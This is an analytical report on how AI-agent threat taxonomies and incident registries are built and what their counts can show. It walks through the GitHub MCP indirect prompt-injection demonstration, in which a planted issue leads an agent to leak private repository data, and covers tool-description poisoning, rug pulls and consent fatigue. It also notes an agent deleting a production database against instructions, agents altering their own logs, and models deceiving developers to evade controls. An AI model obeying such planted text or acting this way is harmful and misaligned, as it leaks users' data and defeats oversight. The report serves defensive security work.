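# How Threat Taxonomies for AI Agents Are Built from Incidents, and What They Can Establish

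## What a threat taxonomy for AI agents is and what it describes

A threat taxonomy for AI agents is a numbered list of the ways these systems can be harmed or cause harm, mostly through the actions of an attacker. Each entry has a name and a definition, and most lists add examples and countermeasures. An AI agent is a system built on a language model that pursues a goal over several steps. It calls tools to do things such as read a file, search a mailbox or run a command, and decides what to do next from the result. Since 2025, standards groups, software companies and security researchers have published several of these lists. Developers use them to decide what to defend against, and testers use them to decide what to try. The entries come from technical specifications, older lists and reports of attacks. The reports are harder to use than they look because a single case often fits under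 several headings.

### One case under several headings

Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) describes an attack on agents that work with GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. The security company's researchers set up a demonstration account with one public repository and several private ones. Anyone may file an issue (a bug report or a comment) on a public repository, and the researchers filed one that contained instructions for an agent. The software developer Willison, in *GitHub MCP Exploited*, reproduces part of the text, which says that the project is amazing but its author lacks recognition, and tells the reader to go through the README files of all the author's repositories and add a chapter. Acting as the account's owner, the researchers then asked Claude Desktop, running Claude 4 Opus, to look at the open issues. The agent read the planted issue, fetched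 data from the private repositories and put it into a pull request, a proposed change that everybody can see. The pull request revealed the names of private projects and the owner's salary and plan to move to South America. By default, Claude Desktop asks the user to confirm each tool call, but Invariant Labs notes that many users choose "Always Allow" and stop watching.

A taxonomy could classify this case by cause, entry point or harm. There are several candidates for the cause. The model treated text in an issue as an instruction, and the owner's credentials gave access to the private repositories as well as the public one. Willison blames the combination of access to private data, exposure to malicious instructions, and a way to send information out. The entry point was indirect prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions in documents, web pages or tool output that it should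 have treated as data. The harm was a leak. All of these descriptions are correct, but they suggest different fixes. For example, one of Invariant Labs' recommendations was a rule that confines an agent to one repository per session, which would have stopped the leak but not the injection.

*MCP-38* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), a list of 38 threats, uses the case as evidence for three entries: MCP-20 (indirect prompt injection), MCP-17 (chaining tools that are harmless on their own) and MCP-24 (data exfiltration through tool output).

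The story also changed as people retold it. Shen and colleagues write that attackers contributed malicious files to public repositories in early 2025, and they list indirect prompt injection as confirmed in production. Their source is the first post in Docker's company blog series *MCP Horror Stories* (2025), and a later Docker post places the case among "real-world security incidents". In a second paper, *MCPThreatHive* (2026), Shen, Toyoda and Leung write that the data came from other users' sessions. Invariant Labs' account, dated 26 May 2025, describes an issue rather than files, and a single user whose repositories the researchers had set up for the purpose. heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* calls it a proof of concept. The case is therefore a demonstrated capability, meaning that somebody showed the attack works, but it is not evidence of realised harm, which would require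 a real party who suffered a consequence.

### How the protocol works, and why text can steer it

The "MCP" in these names is the Model Context Protocol, an open protocol that Anthropic introduced in November 2024 to connect language-model applications to external tools and data. The current specification, Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), defines three roles. The host is the application the user sees, which was Claude Desktop in the GitHub case. It manages permissions and passes text to and from the model. The host also runs one or more clients, each connected to exactly one server. A server is a separate program, on the user's machine or elsewhere on the internet, that gives access to a resource such as a folder, a database, or a GitHub account.

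Model Context Protocol (2025) defines three kinds of features that servers can offer. Tools are functions the model can call, such as one that lists the issues in a repository. Resources are data for the user or the model to read. Prompts are templates for messages and workflows.

A tool call works roughly as follows. The server publishes a manifest for each tool, with a name, a description and an input schema that defines the arguments the tool accepts. The host gives the model the manifests and the user's request. The model reads all of this, picks a tool and fills in the arguments. The client sends the call to the server, which runs it and returns the result as more text that the model reads before its next step.

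The model chooses a tool for each request by reading the tools' descriptions, without a fixed rule linking requests to tools. Shen and colleagues stress that the description field is free text that the protocol does not validate, and that the input schema has its own description fields, where anyone who writes the manifest can add more. A server's publisher could describe a calculator and add a sentence telling the model to read the user's password file first. The model cannot reliably tell that this sentence differs in kind from the rest. Jason Soroko of the security firm Sectigo, quoted by ReversingLabs, explains that this is because instructions and data share one channel, the context window, which is the text the model works from.

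People who write manifests can therefore influence an agent without touching its code, and so can the much larger group of people whose words a tool might return. The GitHub case involves this second group, and Invariant Labs points out that the attack works with fully trusted tools. The protocol's isolation rules help only partly. Under them, a server should not be able to read the whole conversation or see into other servers, which limits what it learns. But they don't limit what a server's text does once the model has read it, and MCP-14 covers a malicious server that overrides the tools of a trusted one.

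The 28 July 2026 version also made the protocol stateless, so each request carries its own version and capabilities. MCP-38 dates from March and describes the older design, which used sessions, and it includes an entry on session hijacking (MCP-03).

### Incident, vulnerability, threat and related terms

Writers on agent security often use the following words interchangeably, and a good deal of confusion about evidence starts there.

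| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Incident | An event in which a system caused harm or nearly did | A thief copies customer records through a company's support agent |
| Vulnerability | A flaw in a particular product | The program mcp-remote runs commands hidden in a web address that a malicious server sends it |
| Weakness | A type of flaw that recurs in many products | Command injection |
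| Threat | Something an adversary could do to a system, with its consequence | An outsider gets private code out of an agent by writing a public issue |
| Technique | A method that an adversary uses for one step of an attack | Planting instructions in a page that the agent will read |
| Risk | A threat weighed by its likelihood and its damage for a given owner | High for a firm whose agent reads public issues and private code, low for a firm whose agent does neither |

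A CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number identifies a specific vulnerability. For instance, CVE-2025-6514 is the flaw in mcp-remote, a client package for MCP. A related list, the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), assigns numbers to types of weakness. A CVE number alone records that a flaw exists, not whether anybody exploited it. Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* reports 99 CVEs for MCP-related software in 2025, but the number of attacks could be far higher or close to zero. CVE counts can also miss the problems that matter most for agents. The GitHub attack, according to Invariant Labs, is "not a flaw in the GitHub MCP server code itself", so a patch to the server cannot remove it. Shen and colleagues nonetheless present both CVE-2025-6514 and the GitHub case as real-world incidents.

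Incident collections have their own definitions of an incident. In *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems*, a review of data sources, Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues (2026) distinguish collections of vulnerabilities, collections of incidents, and descriptions of how adversaries behave. They report that the AI Incident Database, a public archive, counts any alleged harm or near-harm involving an AI system as an incident and files a potential or anticipated harm as an "issue". The archive also stores the texts behind its entries as reports. *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) is report 5264, but its inclusion does not mean that the demonstration it describes caused harm.

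### Taxonomies, ranked lists and catalogues

A taxonomy in the strict sense divides a field according to a principle, ideally so that every threat falls into exactly one category. MCP-38 sorts threats into five broad groups according to the class of countermeasure they call for.

OWASP GenAI Security Project's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* presents its entries as the most critical risks, so it omits lower-ranked risks on purpose, and an omission is a fault only if the ranking is wrong. A catalogue of techniques, by contrast, is not limited to the most critical entries. MITRE (2026), an American non-profit that runs research centres, describes its catalogue ATT&CK as a knowledge base of adversary tactics and techniques "grounded in real-world observations". Tactics are an attacker's aims at a given stage, such as getting in or stealing credentials, and techniques are the means of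 achieving them. MITRE ATT&CK's *Updates* (2026) lists 15 tactics, 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques for enterprise systems in October 2026. One break-in normally involves many of these, so a case can match a dozen entries without the catalogue being defective. A catalogue of this type has no obvious place for an agent that deletes a database by its own mistake, because no adversary is involved.

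People use all three as if they were taxonomies. For example, they tag incidents with entries from a top-ten list, or ask what share of a catalogue a product covers.

### The main numbered schemes

**OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications.** OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, is a non-profit foundation that publishes ranked lists of software risks. The OWASP GenAI Security Project's *OWASP GenAI LLM Top 10 2026*, published on 3 August 2026, names ten risks for applications that use large language models. The first three are prompt injection, sensitive information disclosure and excessive agency, according to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*. Excessive agency, the risk that a system has more tools, permissions or autonomy than its job requires, ranked sixth in the 2025 edition, so a label such as LLM06 is ambiguous without a year. MCP-38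 maps to the 2025 edition.

**OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications.** The OWASP GenAI Security Project (2025) released this separate list on 10 December 2025, with input from more than 100 researchers, practitioners and companies. Its ten risks run from ASI01, Agent Goal Hijack, to ASI10, Rogue Agents. The list is titled as the 2026 edition, which is still current.

**MITRE ATLAS** is the counterpart of ATT&CK for attacks on AI systems. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) describes it as a knowledge base of tactics, techniques and mitigations. Its unit is the technique. Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained* counts 84 techniques and 56 sub-techniques in version 5.1.0 of November 2025, up from 66 techniques the month before. It also lists a further version in February 2026, so any total goes out of date quickly. MITRE ATLAS's *Updates*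 (2025) describes an added field for the level of evidence behind each technique, in which "feasible" means it has worked in a research or academic setting.

Kohnfelder and Garg set out **STRIDE** at Microsoft in April 1999. Its letters stand for six general kinds of threat to any computer system: spoofing, tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. Because these categories are general and have stayed the same, STRIDE is a convenient basis for comparing newer lists.

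Microsoft's AI Red Team, which attacks systems to test them, published version 1.0 of its taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems in April 2025. The team based that version largely on interviews and threat modelling. Version 2.0 followed in 2026, after twelve months of tests on deployed agents. It adds seven failure modes, including goal hijacking, visual attacks on agents that operate a screen, and abuse of MCP and plugins.

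Vulcan Research, part of the firm AIFT, published version 1.0 of **MCP-38** in March 2026. It lists 38 threat categories for a single protocol, MCP. Shen and colleagues derived the categories from the protocol's specification and then checked them against published attacks. The paper labels each category with one or more STRIDE letters and cross-references the list to both OWASP top tens.

### Four claims a taxonomy may make

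Readers may infer from a threat taxonomy that the listed threats exist, that the list is complete, that the threats are distinct from one another, and that some are more common than others. Evidence for one of these conclusions often does little to support the others.

The easiest claim to establish is that an attack is possible, because one working demonstration proves it. The GitHub case is a good demonstration of indirect prompt injection, although later accounts badly misreported it. Under MCP-38's rule for keeping a category, a successful attack in a laboratory is sufficient evidence, as is one in production.

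Completeness is harder, and it can only be judged against a stated set. Shen and colleagues say that they examined every normative feature of the MCP specification. Even if they missed nothing, their claim covers only the protocol as it stood when they read it, and excludes agent failures unrelated to the protocol. Microsoft added seven failure modes to its taxonomy within about a year, partly because new kinds of agent had reached the market. The top-ten lists are not presented as complete.

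Whether the categories are distinct depends on how they are defined and who applies them. A case that fits three entries may involve three separate threats, or the entries may describe the entry point, mechanism and result of a single threat. Experts can argue for either reading of the GitHub case. A better test is to have several people label the same reports and see whether they agree.

Readers of a ranked list are most likely to conclude that the top threats are the most frequent, which is the claim with the least support. For the 2026 edition of its LLM list, the OWASP GenAI Security Project (2026) compared the community's judgement with thousands of recorded incidents. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that prompt injection ranks first because of practitioners' judgement and would not make the top ten by raw incident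 counts. For sensitive information disclosure, which ranks second, practitioners' judgement closely matched the incident records. OWASP explains the gap by saying that teams fight injection hard, so few clean exploits reach a public database. That may well be right, but the counts cannot confirm it, because they would look the same if attackers seldom tried injection. Microsoft's red team found injection through external content the most reliable way into the agents it tested. That is good evidence of how well the attack works when skilled people try it, but little evidence of how often anyone tries it outside a test.

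## How incident collections are assembled and what one record counts

People use collections of incidents to learn how often attacks happen outside tests and what else goes wrong with agents. Whoever builds a collection has to decide where to search, what to include, and when two reports describe the same event. These decisions determine what a count of the records means.

In *The Agent Incident Registry*, Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) set out step by step the decisions they made in building their registry (AIR). It holds 487 records of agent-related events that became public between 2022 and 5 September 2026, when they froze the set for analysis. They built it so that people who design tests for agents can compare those tests with past failures. Their employer sells agent-security products, which they declare as a conflict of interest relevant to both collection and coding.

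### From 602 candidates to 487 records

AIR covers generative systems and embodied autonomous systems. A case qualifies if the system acted, was the target of an AI-specific exposure, produced output that a person acted on, or went through a limited security test. The case must also involve something specific to agents, such as tool use or delegated authority. Kumar and colleagues exclude deepfakes, jailbreaks that only produce text, audits of biased output, disputes over training data, and non-generative software that screens or ranks people.

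The search covered 17 source channels, including existing incident databases, security advisories, disclosures by vendors and independent researchers, academic demonstrations, press reports, and court and regulatory records. It produced 602 candidates, many of them for the same events. Candidates were linked as possible duplicates if they shared an identifier, a source or a quotation, matched on vendor and date, or had similar titles. A curator reviewed every proposed link. Merging the duplicates removed 115 candidates and left 487.

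Kumar and colleagues required each record to have at least one web page they could fetch and a verbatim quotation that establishes the event or the demonstrated vulnerability. They preferred the originating source, such as a vendor, a researcher or a court. When that source was unavailable, they accepted a secondary report and marked the record as medium confidence, as they did for 30 of the 487 records. They quarantined another 52 leads that had no fetchable page and excluded them from all statistics.

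A quotation proves that a source made a claim, but the claim may still be wrong, as Kumar and colleagues acknowledge. Somebody working from Docker's blog could have satisfied the rule by quoting a sentence that places the GitHub demonstration among real-world incidents. Preferring original sources helps, and so does deciding separately how to classify the outcome. In June 2025, for example, researchers showed that a crafted email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, leak data without the user clicking anything in it. The title of a paper on this attack, known as EchoLeak, describes it as a "real-world" exploit, but AIR lists it as a demonstrated capability because no source documents harm to a customer.

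The 115 duplicates do not indicate how many events went undisclosed. If two independent, random searches keep finding the same events, there are probably few left to find, but AIR's channels overlap and are not random samples.

### What one record stands for

An AIR record can represent one event, campaign, coordinated advisory or distinct vulnerability. Several reports of the same event count as one record, and so does a campaign, however many malicious files it spread or people it hit. A vulnerability and a later campaign that exploits it get separate records only if the campaign has its own source and raises a separate question about whether harm actually occurred.

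Counting a malicious package once, however many copies exist, makes sense for a catalogue of mechanisms because every copy works the same way. Counting downloads would also let a single case dominate the collection. One of AIR's research demonstrations had more than 30,000 authentic downloads, so it would outnumber all the other records by about sixty to one.

The drawback is that the records differ enormously in scale. In July 2025 a coding agent on the software platform Replit reportedly deleted a production database during a freeze on changes, despite repeated instructions to leave things alone. That incident counts as one record, and so does a malware campaign with thousands of victims. A category's share of the records therefore doesn't measure its share of the victims. Tallies by threat category also don't add up to the number of records, because one record may carry several codes from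 the OWASP agentic list.

*Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) allows a campaign and one of its component events to have separate records if the smaller event has a date, victim or consequence that somebody might want to look up. It warns editors not to create a record for every post or target. A campaign with one record in AIR could still have three or four in the AI Incident Database, even if both teams follow their own rules.

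### How the other collections count

In September 2024, the AI Incident Database held over 750 incidents, supported by more than 3,000 reports (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024, *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*). Each incident is an editors' summary of one event, so counting reports as incidents would give a total about four times too high.

Atherton and McGregor ask editors creating an incident record to identify a specific event, an AI system, and a harm or near harm that probably would not have happened in much the same way without that system. At least one source must support the essentials. A later lawsuit or investigation normally counts as another report on the same incident. If the same system causes similar harm again for similar reasons, the new event is a "variant" of the first.

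The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, uses software instead of editors. *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes a daily procedure that starts with Event Registry, a service that processes over 150,000 news articles a day and groups those about the same event. Language models sort the AI-related groups into incidents, hazards and unrelated events, first from a summary and then article by article. If the article labels differ from the summary label, the software uses the most common article label. It then compares each new entry with the ten most similar existing ones and uses a language model to determine whether any belong together.

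The OECD's monitor adds articles to an entry for up to four days, and the OECD warns that later articles are likely to become separate events. A case that returns to the news with a court ruling three months later may therefore count twice, whereas an editor at the AI Incident Database would attach the ruling to the original incident. The monitor's daily intake is also unclear, because the same OECD page gives an average of around 10 incidents and hazards in one place and 30 in another.

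AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies) is a hand-curated repository of both incidents and controversies. It defines an incident as a sudden event that becomes public and "causes or potentially causes harm" (quoted in Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026, *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*).

The MIT AI Incident Tracker takes its incidents from the AI Incident Database and relabels them by cause and type of harm, so a pattern that appears in both is only one observation.

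| Collection | What one record is | Who or what decides | Treatment of harm that did not happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIR | An event, campaign, advisory or vulnerability | A human curator | Enters, with a label for unrealised harm |
| AI Incident Database | A specific event or traceable episode | Human editors | Near harm enters; most proofs of concept do not |
| OECD monitor | A group of news articles | Language models | Enters as a "hazard" |
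| AIAAIC | An incident or controversy | Human curators | Enters if the event could cause harm |
| MIT tracker | An incident from the AI Incident Database | Editors of that database | Follows that database |

### Near misses and demonstrations

The last column of the table matters most for AI agents. Wei and Heim write in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) that there was no consensus on what an AI incident is as of July 2025. Their working definition includes near misses, which are events that could have caused harm but did not.

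Atherton and McGregor use a narrower test. They count an event as a near harm only if the system helped start a chain of events that could readily have caused harm, and something outside the system stopped that chain. A robot's dangerous movement is a near harm if a worker cuts the power, but usually not if the robot detects the problem and shuts itself down. This rule excludes trivial malfunctions, but it also excludes many cases in which a safeguard worked, which are needed to judge how well safeguards work.

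In an early round of coding published by the AI Incident Database, 41 of 100 incidents caused harm, 15 were near misses and 44 were unclear. A rule that admits only realised harm would keep the 41, drop the 15 and require a judgement on each of the other 44, so the resulting collection could have anywhere from 41 to 85 entries. Definitions of harm also differ. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology requires, among other things, a direct link between the harm and the behaviour of an AI system, and the AI Incident Database notes that some of its own incidents do not meet that definition.

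A demonstration like the GitHub case is further from harm than a near miss, because the only private data at risk belonged to an account the researchers had set up. It would qualify as a demonstrated capability under AIR's rules. Under Atherton and McGregor's rules, a proof of concept without a real target is generally an "issue" rather than an incident. The OECD monitor could list it as a hazard, but only if it received enough press coverage and the models labelled the articles as describing a hazard.

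The "issue" category was a response to submissions that did not meet the definition of an incident. Two years after the database opened, these had piled up in the review queue, according to *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022). Security researchers produce many such submissions. In AIR, 285 of the 487 records are vulnerability disclosures or research demonstrations, so a rule requiring actual harm would remove more than half of the registry.

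### Realised harm depends on how a case became public

Kumar and colleagues sort their records by how each case surfaced. "In the wild" means somebody observed a real attack or attempt. "Safety failure" covers cases in which no attacker supplied any input, which this report calls no-adversary failures. "Responsible disclosure" covers flaws in released products that a finder reported through the usual channels, and "research demonstration" covers work led by researchers. A separate field records whether the harm occurred.

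| Route to disclosure | Records | With realised harm | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the wild | 110 | 92 | 84% |
| Safety failure | 92 | 87 | 95% |
| Responsible disclosure | 199 | 2 | 1% |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 | 3% |
| All records | 487 | 184 | 38% |

Much of this pattern follows from how cases come to light. When a researcher reports a flaw before anyone exploits it, the case has no victim. People have little reason to write about an agent that deletes the wrong file and restores it a minute later, so the 95% figure for safety failures does not mean that agents' mistakes nearly always hurt someone.

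The two fields are still worth keeping separate because there are exceptions in both directions. In one research demonstration, attacker-controlled code ran on the machines of 16 users who had not consented. In another, the team found 11,908 working credentials, and the affected vendors had to revoke or replace keys. Conversely, 18 of the in-the-wild records involve no realised harm, since an observed attack can fail.

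### Why 24% is not a failure rate

Kumar and colleagues base their claims about what agents do on a smaller group of 336 records, which they call the primary population. These records cover only generative systems, and only cases in which the agent itself acted. This excludes, for example, cases where an attacker targeted the AI system or where a person acted on bad advice from a chatbot. Of these records, 81 (24%) involve realised harm.

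AIR's denominator for this figure is other published records, and their number depends on who publishes. The figure therefore doesn't measure the chance that an agent, or even an agent incident, causes harm. A failure rate needs a count of all the occasions on which something could have gone wrong. The AI Incident Database, for instance, cites an 81-fold fall in aviation deaths since 1970 after adjusting for passenger miles, but AIR has no equivalent of passenger miles.

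Two routes, disclosures and demonstrations, account for 242 of the 336 records, and only three of those records involve realised harm. Of the remaining 94 records, 78 (83%) do. So the overall figure of 24% mostly reflects how many records of each kind the registry contains. If researchers published another 100 harmless demonstrations next year and nothing else happened, the figure would fall to 19% without agents becoming any safer.

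A few prolific publishers can therefore change the result substantially. The largest single source, the independent research site embracethered.com, supplied 75 of the 336 records, none of them with realised harm. Without it, the share of records with realised harm rises from 24% to 31% (81 of 261). Removing the ten largest source sites, which contributed half of the records but only 14 of the 81 cases of harm, raises the share to 40% (67 of 166). The 40% is no more correct than the 24%, because dropping the busiest publishers produces another arbitrary selection.

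Confidence intervals around the 24% describe uncertainty only within the set of disclosed cases. They don't account for events that nobody disclosed or that an English-language search missed. A standard 95% interval runs from 20% to 29%. When Kumar and colleagues resample whole source sites instead of single records, which partly accounts for similarities among records from the same site, the interval widens to between 15% and 38%.

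The same problem affects comparisons within the registry. In the primary population, the share of records with realised harm is 8% for assistants, 8% for agents that ask for approval, 24% for semi-autonomous agents and 54% for fully autonomous ones. But the groups also differ in their disclosure routes. In-the-wild cases and safety failures make up 33 of the 59 fully autonomous records, compared with 7 of the 83 assistant records. When Kumar and colleagues gave each group in the full catalogue the same mix of disclosure routes, the shares were 42%, 41%, 34% and 45%. These adjusted shares are also uncertain, because the figure for agents that ask for approval rests on very few relevant records. More autonomous agents may well cause more harm, but the records in AIR are not enough to establish that.

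The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* groups news reports into 14 themes and tracks each theme's share of coverage over time. The paper correctly describes what it measures as media coverage. A theme can lose share because it became less common, another theme grew, or editors lost interest in it.

### A claim about frequency put to the test

*Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance* (Huwyler, 2025) presents the AI System Threat Vector Taxonomy, which groups 53 threats into nine domains, such as misuse, poisoning and drift. Huwyler concludes from incident records that academics concentrate on novel adversarial attacks, while misuse and unreliable outputs dominate "operational reality".

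The data are 133 incidents reported in the AI Incident Database between 30 May and 17 November 2025. Huwyler puts 81 of them (61%) under misuse, 36 (27%) under unreliable outputs and 7 (5%) under supply chain, which leaves 9 for the other six domains. Huwyler does not say who assigned the labels, how they handled incidents that fit two domains, or whether a second person checked them.

The paper's methods and results sections also contradict each other, so they cannot both describe the same count. In the methods section, the 133 incidents come from 2019 to 2025, and the most prevalent failures are unreliable outputs and biases. In the results section, the period is under six months, misuse is the most prevalent failure, and the count for biases is notably low.

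If the results section is right, it shows only that most of the incidents in this sample fitted a broad category called misuse, which includes prompt injection, jailbreaking, deepfakes, disinformation and employees' unapproved use of AI tools. Huwyler does not break down the 81 cases, so someone securing an agent cannot tell whether they are nearly all deepfakes or include dozens of hijacked agents.

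The step from the database to "operational reality" is the weaker one. A deepfake scam has a clear victim and makes a good news story, so it is more likely to be recorded than a credit model that slowly loses accuracy without visible victims. Huwyler partly accepts this, saying that the low counts for biases and drift probably reflect reporting bias. But the paper keeps its ranking, even though undercounting those categories would inflate the shares for misuse and unreliable outputs.

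The comparison with academic work has a similar flaw. Academic security research mostly produces proofs of concept and unexploited vulnerabilities, which Atherton and McGregor's guide generally excludes from the incident list, so their absence from the sample is a result of the admission rule. The attacks they describe may also be rare in practice, and there are independent reasons to think that attackers prefer easier methods such as phishing, but this sample would look much the same whether or not they were rare. AIR excludes deepfakes altogether, so counting the same months under its rules would probably produce a different ranking.

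Huwyler's paper recommends that people using the taxonomy draw on expert judgement and historical data to estimate how often each threat occurs, then simulate losses to decide how much money to set aside. If a company used the 61% in this estimate, the amount it set aside would depend partly on which incidents journalists prefer to cover.

### What incident reports leave out

Even when a case enters a collection, the public account often has too little detail to show what the agent did. Kumar and colleagues tried to record what privileges the tools had in each case, but the value is unknown for all 487 records. For 390 records, the sources don't show whether a safeguard worked or failed.

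Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Predictable Paths*, drew on input from 23 experts in universities and industry to work out what a report on a compromised agent should contain. They start from the point that a conventional AI system may fail on a single input and output, whereas an agent reaches the harmful step through a sequence of earlier ones. The report should therefore describe the whole sequence. The main elements they propose are these:

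- the messages between user and agent, and the text of the model's reasoning steps;
- everything the agent read from or wrote to its memory, and where any outside data came from;
- the tools available to the agent, and the exact calls it made, with arguments and results;
- the autonomy that the design allowed, and the autonomy that the agent exercised at the time;
- the identity under which the agent acted, and who delegated the task to it;
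- for systems with several agents, which agents took part and what they sent one another.

Several of these come in pairs because an agent's design can differ from what happened in the incident. A Claude Desktop user who has chosen "Always Allow" is running a much more autonomous agent than the default settings provide, and a report that gave only the product's name would miss this. Memory is another example. If an attacker plants an instruction in an agent's memory in March and the agent follows it in May, an investigator who has only the tool calls from May might record the attack as a no-adversary failure.

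These proposals are expert opinion, and the paper does not test them on real incidents. Its contributors also warn that full logs contain personal data and trade secrets and take up a lot of storage. They add that an attacker who knows the reporting scheme could design an attack that leaves nothing reportable, and that a compromised agent might alter its own logs. Pustozerova and colleagues leave open which fields should be compulsory.

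Legal duties to report incidents will add some information, though less than one might hope. Article 73 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents. According to Sidhu and colleagues, providers have 2 days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 days to report a death and 15 days to report other serious incidents. The article has applied since 2 August 2026, but Pustozerova and colleagues note that amendments have postponed the Act's requirements for high-risk systems to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system.

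The duty to report depends on harm, such as death, serious damage to property or an infringement of fundamental rights. A compromised agent does not trigger it without such harm, and vulnerabilities like EchoLeak are reportable only if someone exploits them and causes it. The European Commission's draft template initially requires little detail about mechanism. The first report covers the product's identifiers and software versions, with open-ended questions about what went wrong and the likely cause, and the root cause is left for a later report.

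The Act's logging rules may help investigators more than the reports do. They require systems to log events throughout their lifetime and the logs to be kept for at least six months. But Pustozerova and colleagues point out that the rules do not specify fields for tool calls, memory writes or delegation, and six months may be too short for an attack planted gradually.

Sidhu and colleagues explain that California's SB 53 requires developers of the most capable models to report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Under one category, developers have to report a model that deceives them to evade their controls, even if no harm has occurred, provided the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk. New York's RAISE Act has adopted the same definition. Neither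 law would require developers to report a leak of one company's private code through an ordinary agent.

EU aviation rules suggest what a broader system could look like. They combine compulsory and voluntary reports, remove identifying details and protect people who report from punishment, so a duty to report need not deter people from reporting. Sidhu and colleagues find no widely adopted system of this kind for near misses in AI. None of the duties described here requires a company to disclose how many tasks its agents completed without trouble, which is needed to calculate a failure rate.

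## From a protocol specification and incident evidence to a list of categories

A list of threats can start from past incidents or, before anything has gone wrong, from the design of a system. Shen and colleagues combined the two approaches in MCP-38. They analyzed the parts of the Model Context Protocol to find candidate threats, compared the candidates with existing frameworks, discarded those without evidence of a working attack, and sorted the rest into groups.

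Each approach was meant to correct the other. A list built only from older frameworks would miss the threats those frameworks missed, while one built only from the protocol might include many threats that are plausible in theory but never matter in practice.

### Four surfaces and one question

The first phase divides the protocol into four "surfaces", the places where an attacker could get at it.

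| Surface | What it is | Elements |
|---|---|---|
| User interaction | The boundary between agent and user | Consent prompts, approval dialogs |
| Client | The protocol logic inside the host | Access tokens, session state, stored manifests |
| Protocol | Messages and how they travel | Message format, local and remote connections, authentication headers |
| Server | The provider of tools and data | Tool manifests, input schemas, resource content, the environment where code runs |

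For each surface, Shen and colleagues asked what an adversary could control, inject, forge or exhaust there, and how that would affect the model's decisions or the system's integrity. Each verb suggests different attacks. An attacker who controls how often approval requests appear can wear users down until they approve everything (MCP-23, consent fatigue). An attacker who forges or copies a session identifier can impersonate someone else (MCP-03), and one who traps an agent in an endless loop of paid services exhausts the owner's budget (MCP-33).

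The question assumes an adversary, so it leaves out failures that don't involve one, such as the Replit deletion. The answers also depend on which elements are listed. This list includes tool manifests and resource content but not prompts, which servers can also offer.

### From one field to a numbered threat

The paper's example starts at the server surface, with the tool manifest's unchecked description field. An attacker could write a description that makes the model call the tool with harmful arguments, which could lead to stolen data or hostile code running on the user's machine. Shen and colleagues call this candidate category "tool description poisoning". Identifying it requires the specification and the knowledge that models tend to follow instructions in whatever they read, but no incident.

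In the second phase, Shen and colleagues checked whether each candidate threat had already been described in the two OWASP top tens, ATT&CK, or earlier academic work on attacks against MCP. They treated candidates that a framework fully describes as covered, and gave new numbers only to those described too loosely or not at all. The nearest ATT&CK technique to tool description poisoning, for example, is supply chain compromise, which works by a different mechanism, so the candidate became MCP-10.

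They cite evidence from MCP Security Bench, a set of controlled tests of such attacks on agents. They then place MCP-10 among the threats that call for checking and cleaning manifests.

The same manifest yields several other threats. A tool can imitate the name of a trusted one (MCP-13). A publisher can change a tool's description after the user has approved it, which is known as a rug pull (MCP-16). An attacker can read the manifest to learn what a target can do (MCP-34).

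### When to merge, when to split

One element produced so many candidate threats that Shen and colleagues needed a rule for deciding which were the same. They merged candidates that shared a root cause and an attack surface, and split any candidate that contained different mechanisms or needed different countermeasures.

Separating MCP-11 (full schema poisoning) from MCP-10 is reasonable. Attackers can hide instructions in any part of the input schema, including a parameter's title or default value. Researchers at the security firm CyberArk got a model to follow instructions in an extra field that the schema should not have contained. Cleaning the description would miss that field, but strict validation would reject it. The two categories still overlap, because one MCP-10 attack scenario also hides its instruction in the schema.

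The two rules can also conflict. MCP-16 is the rug pull attack, and MCP-27 is the protocol's inability to detect that a tool has changed, which makes the attack possible. They share a root cause, and their entries recommend much the same remedies, mainly signed definitions and stored hashes (short fingerprints that reveal any change). The merge rule seems to apply, but one could argue that the mechanisms differ. Shen and colleagues do not explain individual decisions, so readers can't tell how they settled this one.

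MCP-14 has the reverse problem, since it puts two different attacks in one category. In the summary table, a malicious server overrides a trusted server's tool by using the same name. In the detailed entry, the malicious server leaves instructions in the model's context that change how the model uses the trusted tool, for instance by adding a hidden recipient to every email. Unique tool names would prevent the first attack but not the second, so under the paper's own rule they should be separate categories.

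### Grouping by remedy

The last phase sorts the threats into five groups, mainly by the type of countermeasure they need:

- **Semantic manipulation and poisoning:** validate manifests and remove instructions from them.
- **Prompt injection and boundary breaking:** isolate outside content inside the host application.
- **Identity, trust and supply chain:** sign manifests, authenticate servers and write secure server code.
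- **Access control and logic drift:** enforce permissions and policies while the agent runs.
- **Data exfiltration and resource abuse:** monitor where data flows and set quotas.

This is a practical way to arrange a list, because an engineering team can take on a whole group at once. But some threats are in the wrong group. Shen and colleagues write that the identity and supply chain group includes traditional web vulnerabilities, yet their table puts those (MCP-09) in the prompt injection group. The prompt injection group also contains path traversal (MCP-08), where an attacker uses a crafted file path to reach files outside the permitted folder. The remedy listed for path traversal is to resolve the path fully and check that it stays inside an allowed folder. Isolating outside content would not fix it.

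### The same exercise on four protocols

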